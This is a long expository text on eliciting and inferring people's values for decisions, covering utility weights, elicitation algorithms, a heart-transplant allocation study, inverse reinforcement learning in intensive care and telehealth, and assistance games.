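A weight measures how much a person cares about going from the bottom of one scale to the top, compared with doing the same on the other scales. Ruth may give survival a large weight if its scale runs from one year to ten, but she will probably give it a small one if the scale runs from nine years to ten, even though she cares just as much about staying alive. Asking her how important survival is without showing her the range produces a number that the formula can't use.

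The additive form also rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose one coin toss leads either to a long life with good function or to a short life with poor function. A second toss leads either to a long life with poor function or to a short life with good function. Under the additive formula, the two tosses have the same expected utility whatever the weights are. But a patient who thinks extra years are worth having only if she can look after herself will prefer the first toss. To represent her preference, an analyst needs a formula with an extra term for the combination of survival and function.

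### Choosing before the weights are known

Suppose that Ruth's preferences pass this test and that she must choose between two treatments. Treatment A scores 0.9 on survival and 0.3 on function, and B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If w is her weight on survival, her weight on function is 1 − w, and

U(A) = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

U(B) = 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

A is better when 0.3 + 0.6w > 0.8 − 0.2w, or w > 0.625. Her doctor therefore only needs to know whether her w is above 0.625.

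Pairwise comparisons can often show this without measuring w exactly. The doctor first describes two imaginary outcomes, one scoring 0.7 on survival and 0.3 on function, and the other with the scores reversed. Ruth will prefer the first if w is above 0.5. If she prefers the second, w is below 0.5, B is the better treatment, and the doctor can stop asking. If she prefers the first, the doctor describes another pair, scoring 0.7 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.8. The first outcome scores 0.2 higher on survival and 0.6 lower on function, so she will prefer it only if 0.2w > 0.6(1 − w), or w > 0.75. If she does, A is the better treatment, whether w is 0.76 or 0.99.

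If her weight lies between 0.5 and 0.75, the choice is still open. The doctor could then ask at 0.625, which amounts to asking Ruth whether she prefers A or B. With two simple options, asking her that at the start would have been quicker. Questions about weights are more useful when there are hundreds of options, when an option is a policy covering years of treatment, or when the same answers must also guide later decisions.

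Sometimes the questions have to stop early. Suppose that Ruth has answered only the first one, so the doctor knows that w is at least 0.5. One way to choose is to find the most that each treatment could cost her. The maximum regret of an option x is

MR(x) = max over possible w of [U(best option given w) − U(x given w)]

Treatment A falls furthest behind B when w is 0.5, where A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.7, so A's maximum regret is 0.1. B falls furthest behind A when w is 1, where B is worth 0.6 and A is worth 0.9, so B's maximum regret is 0.3. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is A. Craig Boutilier and colleagues brought this rule into preference elicitation in the 2000s. The doctor can also use it to decide when to stop asking questions. If Ruth's second answer puts w between 0.5 and 0.75, each treatment has a maximum regret of 0.1. If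 a loss of 0.1 is tolerable, the doctor can stop there and recommend either.

Minimax regret doesn't require a probability for each possible weight, which is an advantage when nobody has surveyed people like Ruth. The drawback is that it makes no use of survey data when they exist. Suppose a survey found that most patients who answer as she did have a weight near 0.55. At that weight B is worth 0.69 and A only 0.63, so B would probably be the better choice, but minimax regret would still pick A because w might be 1.

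### Cutting down the possible weights

With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a line, and with more they form a solid with many dimensions. If a person prefers outcome x to outcome y, her weights must satisfy

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + w_d(x_d − y_d) ≥ 0

This inequality cuts the solid along a flat surface and rules out everything on one side. Cutting-plane methods, also called polyhedral methods, repeat this step. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the standard loop. The program starts with a region that contains the true weights and constructs a pair of outcomes whose comparison will cut the region roughly in half. It asks which outcome the person prefers, keeps the half that fits the answer, and repeats until the region is small enough.

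A region can lose half its volume again and again and still be long and thin, so two sets of weights at opposite ends might lead to different treatment recommendations. Wei and colleagues say it was an open question whether the usual method always narrows the region to a single point. Their method first chooses a set of perpendicular cuts through the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the region, then works out which questions would produce those cuts. They prove that the region's width shrinks at a steady rate with each set of cuts.

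The proof assumes that people never answer wrongly. If Ruth is tired and picks the wrong outcome once, the program discards her true weights and can't recover them from later answers. Practical systems allow a margin of error around each cut, or keep a probability for every set of weights instead of ruling any out.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) compare a learner that chooses its own comparisons with one that is given them, in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. They prove that the second learner can predict answers to further comparisons of the same kind, but for many distributions of data it can't recover the weights, even if every answer is correct. For example, if all the comparisons in Ruth's records had tipping points below 0.5, a weight of 0.55 and one of 0.95 would fit them equally well. Either would predict her next answer of that kind, but they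 lead to different treatment recommendations. A learner that chooses its questions can tell which of the two weights fits Ruth by asking her about a comparison with a tipping point between them.

### How many questions are necessary

These methods work because a linear utility function has few unknowns. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead assume only that utility is monotone, meaning that improving an attribute never makes an outcome worse.

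Among outcomes that are good on exactly half of their attributes, each is worse than any other on at least one attribute, so a monotone utility function can approve any selection of them and reject the rest. Learning that someone approves one of these outcomes therefore gives no information about the others. With 20 attributes, there are 184,756 such outcomes. Finding one that two people both approve in effect requires comparing two lists of that length, and computer scientists have proved that this takes communication proportional to the length of the lists. The lists grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so the number of questions needed in the worst case does too.

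Linear utilities require far fewer questions. If the analyst wants to know the utilities of d attributes to within an error ε, the number of sets of weights that are far enough apart to matter grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). A comparison has three possible answers (the first outcome, the second or a tie), so Q comparisons can distinguish at most 3^Q sets of weights. Q must therefore be at least on the order of d log(1/ε). For six attributes and an error of 0.05, this is about 14 questions, ignoring a constant factor. Each additional attribute adds a few questions instead of multiplying the total. However, the utility function will be wrong for anyone whose values don't fit a weighted sum.

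### Setting priorities for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues applied these ideas to the US system for allocating donor hearts. The current rules sort patients into 68 priority tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, then rank them by waiting time within each tier. Officials are considering a replacement that would give each patient a score, as the country already does for lungs. To set the score's weights, they ask people which of two patient characteristics, such as blood type and distance, should count for more.

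Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. To say how much distance should count, a person would have to know how a change in the rule would affect deaths and wasted hearts across the country, which is a matter for simulation. They asked people to compare results of the whole system instead. One question offered these two:

| Outcome | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
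| Life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Untransplanted patients alive after a year | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average miles a heart travels | 854 | 805 |

Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call". Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor areas.

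This approach can miss the views of people who care about the rule itself. Some think it is wrong to pass over the patient who has waited longest, whatever the national totals, and they can't express that view by comparing six totals unless the researchers add a seventh total for it.

The program chose its questions in two phases. The first was a cutting-plane phase of up to 30 questions. For each one, the program took a point near the middle of the remaining weights and built two outcomes that would tie at that point, varying them in the direction where it was least certain. If the remaining region was still too wide, the program began a second phase with a list of millions of imaginary outcomes, constructed so that a person's favourite would have scores in the same proportions as her weights. It removed every outcome that her earlier answers had ruled out, drew a small random sample from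 the rest, and asked her to compare pairs until it could rank the sample. It then used the ranking to remove other outcomes that could not be her favourite, and repeated these steps until few were left. Unlike the first phase, the second has a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions, but on its own it needed more than 100 in simulations at high precision. In the same simulations, the combined method needed about as many questions as an earlier algorithm by Ge and colleagues, and its error was 30% lower when the simulated answers were unreliable.

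Twenty-six people recruited from academic communities completed the survey, 14 of them with doctorates. Another 22 gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. Those who finished answered 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74), then ten more to test the result. That is far more than the dozen or so that a sick patient might tolerate, and almost half of these healthy volunteers didn't finish.

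The fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80.0% if we leave out the 12 answers of "too close to call". Many of the errors were on close calls, since accuracy rises to 91.2% if we forgive errors where the two options differed by less than 0.1 on the fitted scale.

Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. To test whether a weighted sum misses something that people can put into words, the researchers gave LLMs these participants' answers and explanations and asked the LLMs to predict the test answers. The fitted weights were right 82.3% of the time for this group. The best LLM method reached 79.2% with the fitted weights in its prompt, and the best without them reached 73.1%. The fitted weights beat the best LLM method by only four of 130 test answers, so the two may be equally good. The explanations gave the LLMs no visible advantage,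 though two of the three models were small.

On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to life years gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, 0.12 to the share of patients transplanted within a year, 0.10 to transplants for hard-to-match patients, 0.09 to transplants for patients from poor areas, and 0.04 to distance. They disagreed considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for survival on the waiting list and 0.16 for hard-to-match patients, which is larger than the average weight itself. Averaging the weights gives the policy with the highest total utility only if one person's unit of utility equals another's. The researchers made the units equal by scaling everyone's weights to the same length, which is a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, preferences alone give no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

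The last step was to compute a policy. Zilberstein and colleagues took donor and patient records from January to March 2019 and calculated the allocation that would have scored best on the average weights, given full knowledge of who would arrive later. They trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, then simulated April to December 2019. They compared the results with those of the current rules and of a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years.

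| Result | Current rules | Greedy | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Untransplanted patients alive after a year | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
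| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by the utility of the allocation with perfect foresight. Most of the rise from 0.66 to 0.95 did not depend on asking people about their values. The greedy policy reaches 0.92 without elicited weights, and life years account for about nine tenths of the new policy's advantage over the current rules. The participants' answers account for the last 0.03. Compared with the greedy policy, the new policy yields a tenth of a life year less per heart but raises the transplant rate for patients from poor areas by more than five percentage points.

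All of these ratios assume that the elicited utility function is right. The researchers scored every policy on the same average weights they had used to train the new one, so a ratio of 0.95 shows that the optimisation worked but is no evidence that the weights were good. The life years are also estimates from a statistical model, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived had they received a heart that went to someone else. If those estimates hold, the new policy's advantage over the current rules is fairly secure, since it does better on five of the six outcomes and only someone who cared a great deal about distance would prefer the current rules. The choice between the new policy and the greedy one depends more on whose values are used, and patients waiting for a heart might weigh the outcomes differently from 26 people in academic communities.

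## Inferring values from behaviour

An adviser can infer what people value from what they do instead of asking them. Economists call this revealed preference, a theory that Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. Its supporters trust choices more than answers, because people can give an answer without having to act on it. A patient may tell an interviewer that she would put up with any side effect to live longer, but if she stops taking her tablets when they make her sick, her doctor has reason to doubt it. Behaviour also leaves records, so nobody has to answer 40 questions, as respondents did in the heart-transplant survey.

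### From actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this idea to sequences of decisions. Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The analyst knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, sees the policy or some trajectories, and looks for the rewards. This reverses the usual problem, in which the analyst knows the rewards and looks for the best policy.

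A program could copy the behaviour, as the self-steering car did, but a copied policy is little help when the situation changes. If a hospital gets a new drug, a program that has inferred the doctors' goals can work out when to use it.

People don't always choose their best option, so most IRL methods assume only that they choose better actions more often. The usual formula is

P(a in state s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

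Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and the sum runs over all available actions. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to choose the best one. With two actions and β = 1, this is the formula VISTA uses for people's answers to questions.

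One derivation starts from entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which measures how random a choice is. Suppose that a person's choice probabilities p maximise

Σ p(a) × Q(a) + H(p)/β

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives log p(a) = β × Q(a) + constant, which is the formula above. This formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves a given average value, so using it means assuming as little as possible about the person beyond that average.

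Suppose that Ruth has a painkiller that makes her drowsy, and that each evening she either takes it or skips it. Her doctor considers two reward functions equally likely. If Ruth cares most about comfort, taking the tablet is worth 1 and skipping it 0. If she cares most about staying alert, the values are the other way round. With β = 1, someone who wants to stay alert skips the tablet with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and someone who wants comfort skips it with probability 27%. Ruth skips it. The chance that she cares most about alertness is now

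0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 73%

With β = 3 the same evening would raise it to 95%, and with β = 0 it would stay at 50%, because random behaviour carries no information. The result depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so the doctor can't tell whether Ruth cares a little and chooses carefully, or cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

The formula allows for random mistakes but not for repeated ones. If Ruth skips the tablet ten evenings in a row, the odds in favour of alertness rise to about 22,000 to 1, even at β = 1. If she is actually skipping it because she can't open the bottle, her doctor will be almost certain of the wrong explanation.

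When decisions come in sequence, Q depends on what happens later, so a program has to solve the whole decision process again for each reward function it tries. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the main methods. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior over reward functions and draws samples from the posterior, as Ruth's doctor did with only two candidates. Maximum-entropy IRL describes behaviour by features, such as miles driven or hours on a ventilator, and gives each feature a weight in the reward. If people accumulate more of a feature than the model predicts, the program raises that feature's weight, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted averages match the observed ones.

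These methods work well with plenty of data. An early version predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in trips held back for testing. Google Maps later used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### The same model in economics

Economists had already built almost the same model, called dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices to sequences of choices. People in this model always choose the action with the highest value Q(s, a) + ε(a), where the person sees the shock ε(a) but the analyst doesn't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the choice probabilities take the exponential form with β = 1/σ.

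The economists' model and Bayesian IRL use nearly identical mathematics, but their different interpretations can lead to different advice. Suppose Ruth usually skips her painkiller but takes it three evenings out of ten. In the economists' model, she had a reason on those evenings, perhaps worse pain. In Bayesian IRL, taking it was a mistake. An adviser who thought she had a reason would leave the decision to her every evening, while one who thought she had made a mistake might remind her to skip the tablet.

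Economists mainly use the inferred preferences to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners that was estimated under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Researchers then used it to simulate lower taxes. Field experiments can test such predictions directly, and in at least two, a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

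Behaviour also depends on beliefs. A man who refuses an operation may dread surgery, or he may think that the death rate is ten times what it is. Most models avoid this problem by assuming that people know the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust mention researchers who instead assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and inferred what the players believed about their serves. With patients, however, both the reward and the beliefs are usually uncertain.

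### When many rewards fit

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the person knows all the probabilities and never makes a mistake. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. Ng and Russell chose a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, and they called this method a heuristic. The exponential formula rules out the zero reward in most cases, because equal values would imply purely random choices.

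The formula does not remove another ambiguity, called shaping. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ given s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

where the discount factor γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one. The person gains h on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole course of treatment, everything cancels except h for the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

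For example, suppose 80% of attempts to take a patient off the ventilator on one ward succeed, and the other patients go straight back on. Let h be 5 for patients who are off the ventilator and 0 for those who are on it or have gone home, and ignore discounting. The new reward adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 for every attempt and subtracts 5 when a patient who is off the ventilator goes home. These cancel on average, since 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, so nobody could tell from a doctor's behaviour on this ward which of the two rewards is hers.

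The choice of reward matters once the program gives advice elsewhere. On a ward with frailer patients, where only half the attempts succeed, the new reward still adds 4 per attempt but subtracts only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average. If the doctor's true reward is the original one, a program using the new one will take patients off the ventilator too readily.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem. If people follow the exponential formula, and the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, behaviour determines the reward except for shaping terms of this kind. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of how often a person takes each action is always one of the rewards that fit. It predicts her behaviour perfectly, but using it amounts to claiming that she likes whatever she does.

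Economists usually pick one reward by assuming that they know the value of some action in every state, for instance that doing nothing is always worth 0. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a model can fit the data perfectly even when the assumption is false. It would often be false in medicine, since doing nothing has different consequences for a dying patient than for a healthy one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns for similar reasons against treating a learned reward as a measure of people's welfare.

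### The doctor who always sedates

The discussion so far has assumed that the person at least tries to get what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skills, biases and habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

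Consider a doctor in intensive care who keeps every patient on a ventilator deeply sedated. At least three explanations fit:

- She is rational, and her reward R is 1 for sedating a patient and 0 for anything else.
- She is anti-rational, always choosing the action with the lowest reward, and her reward is −R. She wants her patients awake and does the opposite.
- She sedates out of fixed habit, whatever her reward is, and her reward is 0 for everything.

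A program designed to help her would continue the sedation under the first explanation, stop it under the second, and have no reason to do either under the third. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. They add that, whatever the program does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

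Preferring simple explanations does not exclude the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But each of the three explanations needs only the policy and a line or two of extra code, such as "give 1 for what the policy does and choose the highest reward", so all three are among the simplest available. Any more sensible explanation also has a mirror image of almost the same length, made by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.

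The true explanation is probably longer. Perhaps the doctor wants her patients to be comfortable and go home soon, but overestimates their distress because she remembers one who pulled out a breathing tube. To write this down, a programmer would have to specify how strong her bias is and when it affects her, which can't be inferred from the policy alone. A preference for simplicity would favour the crude explanations over the true one.

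The results about short explanations and mirror images are proved for programming languages whose basic steps are short. The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and even change their own minds.

Watching for longer does not help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows the complete policy. Watching in more places does not help either, because an anti-rational doctor with reward −R would act exactly like a rational one with reward R in every hospital.

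Yet people infer each other's values every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and how sensibly they act, which don't come from observation alone. Few people would seriously believe that the doctor is anti-rational. Habit is harder to rule out in practice because doctors do have habits, and a program has to determine whether sedation is a habit or a value before deciding whether to continue it.

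### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The exponential formula is itself a normative assumption. With a positive β, it excludes the anti-rational doctor and treats frequent actions as valuable. Researchers can also build in particular biases, such as overweighting the near future, but they have to describe each bias correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how much of the reward remains undetermined under each of the most common models of behaviour, and gives exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

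If the model of behaviour is right, observing people in different conditions can remove the ambiguity that shaping creates. On the ward with frailer patients, the doctor would attempt to remove ventilators more often under the second reward than under the first, so her behaviour there would show which reward is hers. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two environments can be enough to recover the reward, up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the same reward applies in both, that behaviour follows the exponential formula, and that the transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough that no shaping term except a constant works in both.

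Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a negative result about inferring values from behaviour in decision processes that contain a variable the person's actions can't influence, such as a patient's age.

An analyst who can choose the environments in which to observe a person needs only a few to infer that person's rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a learner that can observe the person in any environment it likes. The learner needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to learn the rewards of d states to within an error ε. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, that is about 12, ignoring a constant factor.

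Real learners have a fixed list of environments and can get only a few demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this case. The program first collects demonstrations from the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the environment where a demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. After n rounds, the loss from using the estimate in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

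The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert follows the exponential formula and that the program knows β. If the expert falls short of the formula, an extra error remains in proportion to the shortfall. The method suits driving simulators, where a programmer can easily make the road icy. A hospital can't vary how its patients respond to a drug, though it could watch doctors treat simulated patients.

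A more cautious approach keeps every reward that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible result. An analyst might allow a junior doctor a larger shortfall than a senior one. The method keeps only the rewards under which each doctor stays within their limit, so adding more doctors can only shrink the set.

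Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming that the limits never exclude the true reward and that the transition probabilities are known. The first is that the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour comes close to the best policy and their limits are tight. The second holds even if nobody is close to the best, but it requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some doctor's behaviour rules it out, which can happen only if that doctor's limit is nearly exact. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever people do most often, so it can stay wrong in cases where this method succeeds.

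The set still includes a constant reward, which makes everyone's behaviour equally good, so the analyst needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. The limits are also normative assumptions, because someone has to decide how badly each doctor performs before knowing what counts as good performance.

An analyst can also test whether someone's choices fit any utility function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities for people who maximise utility but for whom gathering information takes effort. The inequalities have a solution exactly when a person's choices across several environments are consistent with that description, so if there is no solution, the description is wrong. The exponential formula with an unrestricted reward can't be ruled out this way in a single environment, because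 some reward always fits.

### Ventilation and sedation in intensive care

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied Bayesian IRL to records from a Boston hospital. The study used 707 admissions in which patients on a ventilator received the sedative propofol, and excluded patients who were ventilated for less than a day or were not successfully discharged. The data gave 13 facts about the patient, such as heart rate, oxygen level and age, for every ten minutes of each stay. Each action available to the doctors combined a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four levels of sedation.

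Earlier work and clinical guidelines supplied the reward's seven components, including keeping vital signs in a normal range and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator, so the program had to learn only their weights. It learned them from 566 admissions. The researchers then computed the best policy for those weights and compared it with what doctors did in the other 141 admissions. They did the same for equal weights and for three sets of random weights.

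| Weights | Both actions matched | Ventilation matched | Sedation matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random (three sets) | 14.1–23.5% | 34.9–45.7% | 39.1–54.1% |

The inferred weights were 0.26 for normal vital signs and 0.28 for time on the ventilator, compared with 0.14 for each component under equal weights. Yu, Liu and Zhao conclude that doctors prioritise these two components. But equal weights matched the doctors' actions almost as well, so this comparison gives their conclusion little support. The random weights did much worse, which suggests that some priorities can be ruled out from the records, but a single set can't be identified.

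The near-perfect match on ventilation is also less impressive than it looks, since a patient's ventilator status probably rarely changes within ten minutes. On sedation, the policy agreed with doctors more often when their patients did worse. It matched 63.4% of doses for patients whom doctors had to put on a ventilator more than once, but 44.5% for those who came off it successfully the first time.

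*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) observes that some doctors in clinical records act at the right moment while others act late or inconsistently, even when the patient survives. This is a problem for a method that treats doctors as experts, because selecting successful cases does not ensure good demonstrations.

A doctor may also have seen something that nobody recorded. If a patient was pulling at her breathing tube, a high dose of propofol might have been sensible, but a program given only her heart rate and oxygen level could infer that the doctor valued sedation for its own sake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how such missing observations could explain doctors' apparent departures from good treatment.

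### Appointments by video

In intensive care, doctors make the choices and patients are usually sedated. *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning for telehealth* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) instead tried to learn patients' own preferences from whether they attended appointments. It applied maximum-entropy IRL to 1,026 courses of care at an immunology clinic in Brisbane, averaging about 2.5 appointments each. The model had states for an upcoming appointment, either in person or by video, and for leaving the clinic through discharge, hospital admission or removal from its list. At each appointment, the patient could attend or not.

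On a scale from −1 to 1, the inferred reward was −0.71 for video appointments and −0.76 for in-person appointments. The researchers interpret the difference of 0.05 as a small preference for video. Patients who needed an interpreter preferred in-person appointments by 0.23, and First Nations patients preferred video by the same amount. The largest difference, 0.71 in favour of video, was among patients who paid privately, but there were only eight of them.

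The clinic decided which of the two kinds of appointment each patient got, and patients decided only whether to attend. The clinic experts who estimated the transition probabilities said that 95% of patients started in person and that the chance of switching after attending an appointment was 1 in 1,000. Few patients can have experienced both kinds, so the model is mostly comparing different people. Someone who missed an appointment might have disliked the format, but might equally have recovered or been unable to leave work.

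The results also conflict with each other. The inferred rewards favour video, but the same model predicts that patients are about 2% more likely to miss a video appointment than one in person. An earlier logistic regression on the same data gave the opposite result. The preference for video agrees with a separate discrete-choice experiment on similar patients. That experiment is better evidence of what patients want because they stated their preferences directly.

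### Whose values are in the record

The choices in a treatment record may be the doctors' rather than the patients', as with recorded resuscitation instructions. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, which compares ways of bringing preferences into treatment policies, classifies clinical IRL as a method for learning experts' implicit preferences from their actions. This accurately describes the intensive care study, whose weights may give some evidence of how doctors in one hospital balanced sedation against time on the ventilator, but little of what their patients wanted.

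Outside intensive care, the doctor proposes a treatment, the patient agrees or refuses, and an insurer may influence the decision. If Ruth's record shows that she stopped taking a blood thinner, the reason could be her fear of bleeding, her doctor's fear of it, or the price. A reward function inferred from thousands of such records would mix the values of all these people. One inferred from a randomised trial would reflect nobody's values, because the treatments were assigned by chance.

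The mixture matters most when a doctor departs from usual practice. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes earlier work that used IRL to compare individual doctors with the consensus and treated departures from it as poor decisions. The paper proposes instead that when a doctor overrides an AI system's treatment recommendation, the system should learn from the doctor. But if the doctor overrode the recommendation because Ruth refused the treatment, the first method would count her refusal as the doctor's error, and the second could teach the system to stop recommending the treatment to patients who would want it. To avoid these mistakes, either method would need a record of the doctor's reason.

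Some behaviour is the patient's alone, such as taking tablets at home, and it can reveal priorities she has never put into words, especially for decisions she makes every day. But many decisions in this field, such as whether to have a last round of chemotherapy, come up only once, so there is no earlier behaviour of the same kind to learn from. Ruth also doesn't choose her actions to show what she values, as a person might in an assistance game, where she knows that the machine is trying to learn her goal. Her doctor can count the tablets left in the bottle, but would still have to ask why she didn't take them.

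## Helping a person whose goal is uncertain

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner only watches, so it can't ask Ruth why she left her tablets in the bottle. Decision analysts ask questions, but they usually finish before they recommend anything. A fourth approach treats watching, asking and acting as options in a single decision problem, so an assistant can start helping before it knows exactly what the person wants and learn more while it helps.

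*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why a robot shouldn't simply infer a person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that adopted its owner's desire for morning coffee would seek coffee for itself instead of bringing it to her. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's reward as whatever is good for her. The second, harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as she would if nobody were learning from her. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where she keeps the spare beans, and if it could ask what the steam button does.

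### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a hidden-goal Markov decision process, which adds a finite set of goals to a Markov decision process. At the start, a goal is drawn at random, and the person knows it but the assistant doesn't. The person and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant can choose to do nothing. The person follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and the goal and need not be good. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward from the person's point of view, using all the person's past actions as evidence about her goal.

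In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the person is a second player who can adapt to the assistant. Their game keeps the states and the discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process, and changes or adds these parts:

- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot, and the next state depends on what both of them do.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, describes what the person wants.
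- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward at each step, and both players receive it.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which the first state and θ come. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The players receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict, and they differ only in what they know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to store the history behind that posterior. Researchers now call both models "assistance games".

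### Ask or act

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a person wants A and a 40% chance that she wants B. The right action is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. The assistant can also ask her first, and she will answer truthfully, but the time and trouble of asking reduces the payoff by 1.

Value of acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Value of asking first = 10 − 1 = 9

The assistant should ask. The answer raises the expected value of its decision from 2 to 10, and this gain of 8 is called the value of information. Asking is worthwhile whenever its burden is less than that gain. If the assistant assigns probability p to A, acting at once is worth 20p − 10, so asking is worthwhile when its burden is less than 20(1 − p). With a burden of 1, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure of A.

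Acting first can be better if mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose the person will point out a wrong action, and having to correct it reduces the total value from 10 to 8. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking. Guessing and waiting for complaints is often reasonable for an assistant formatting a letter, but not for a surgeon.

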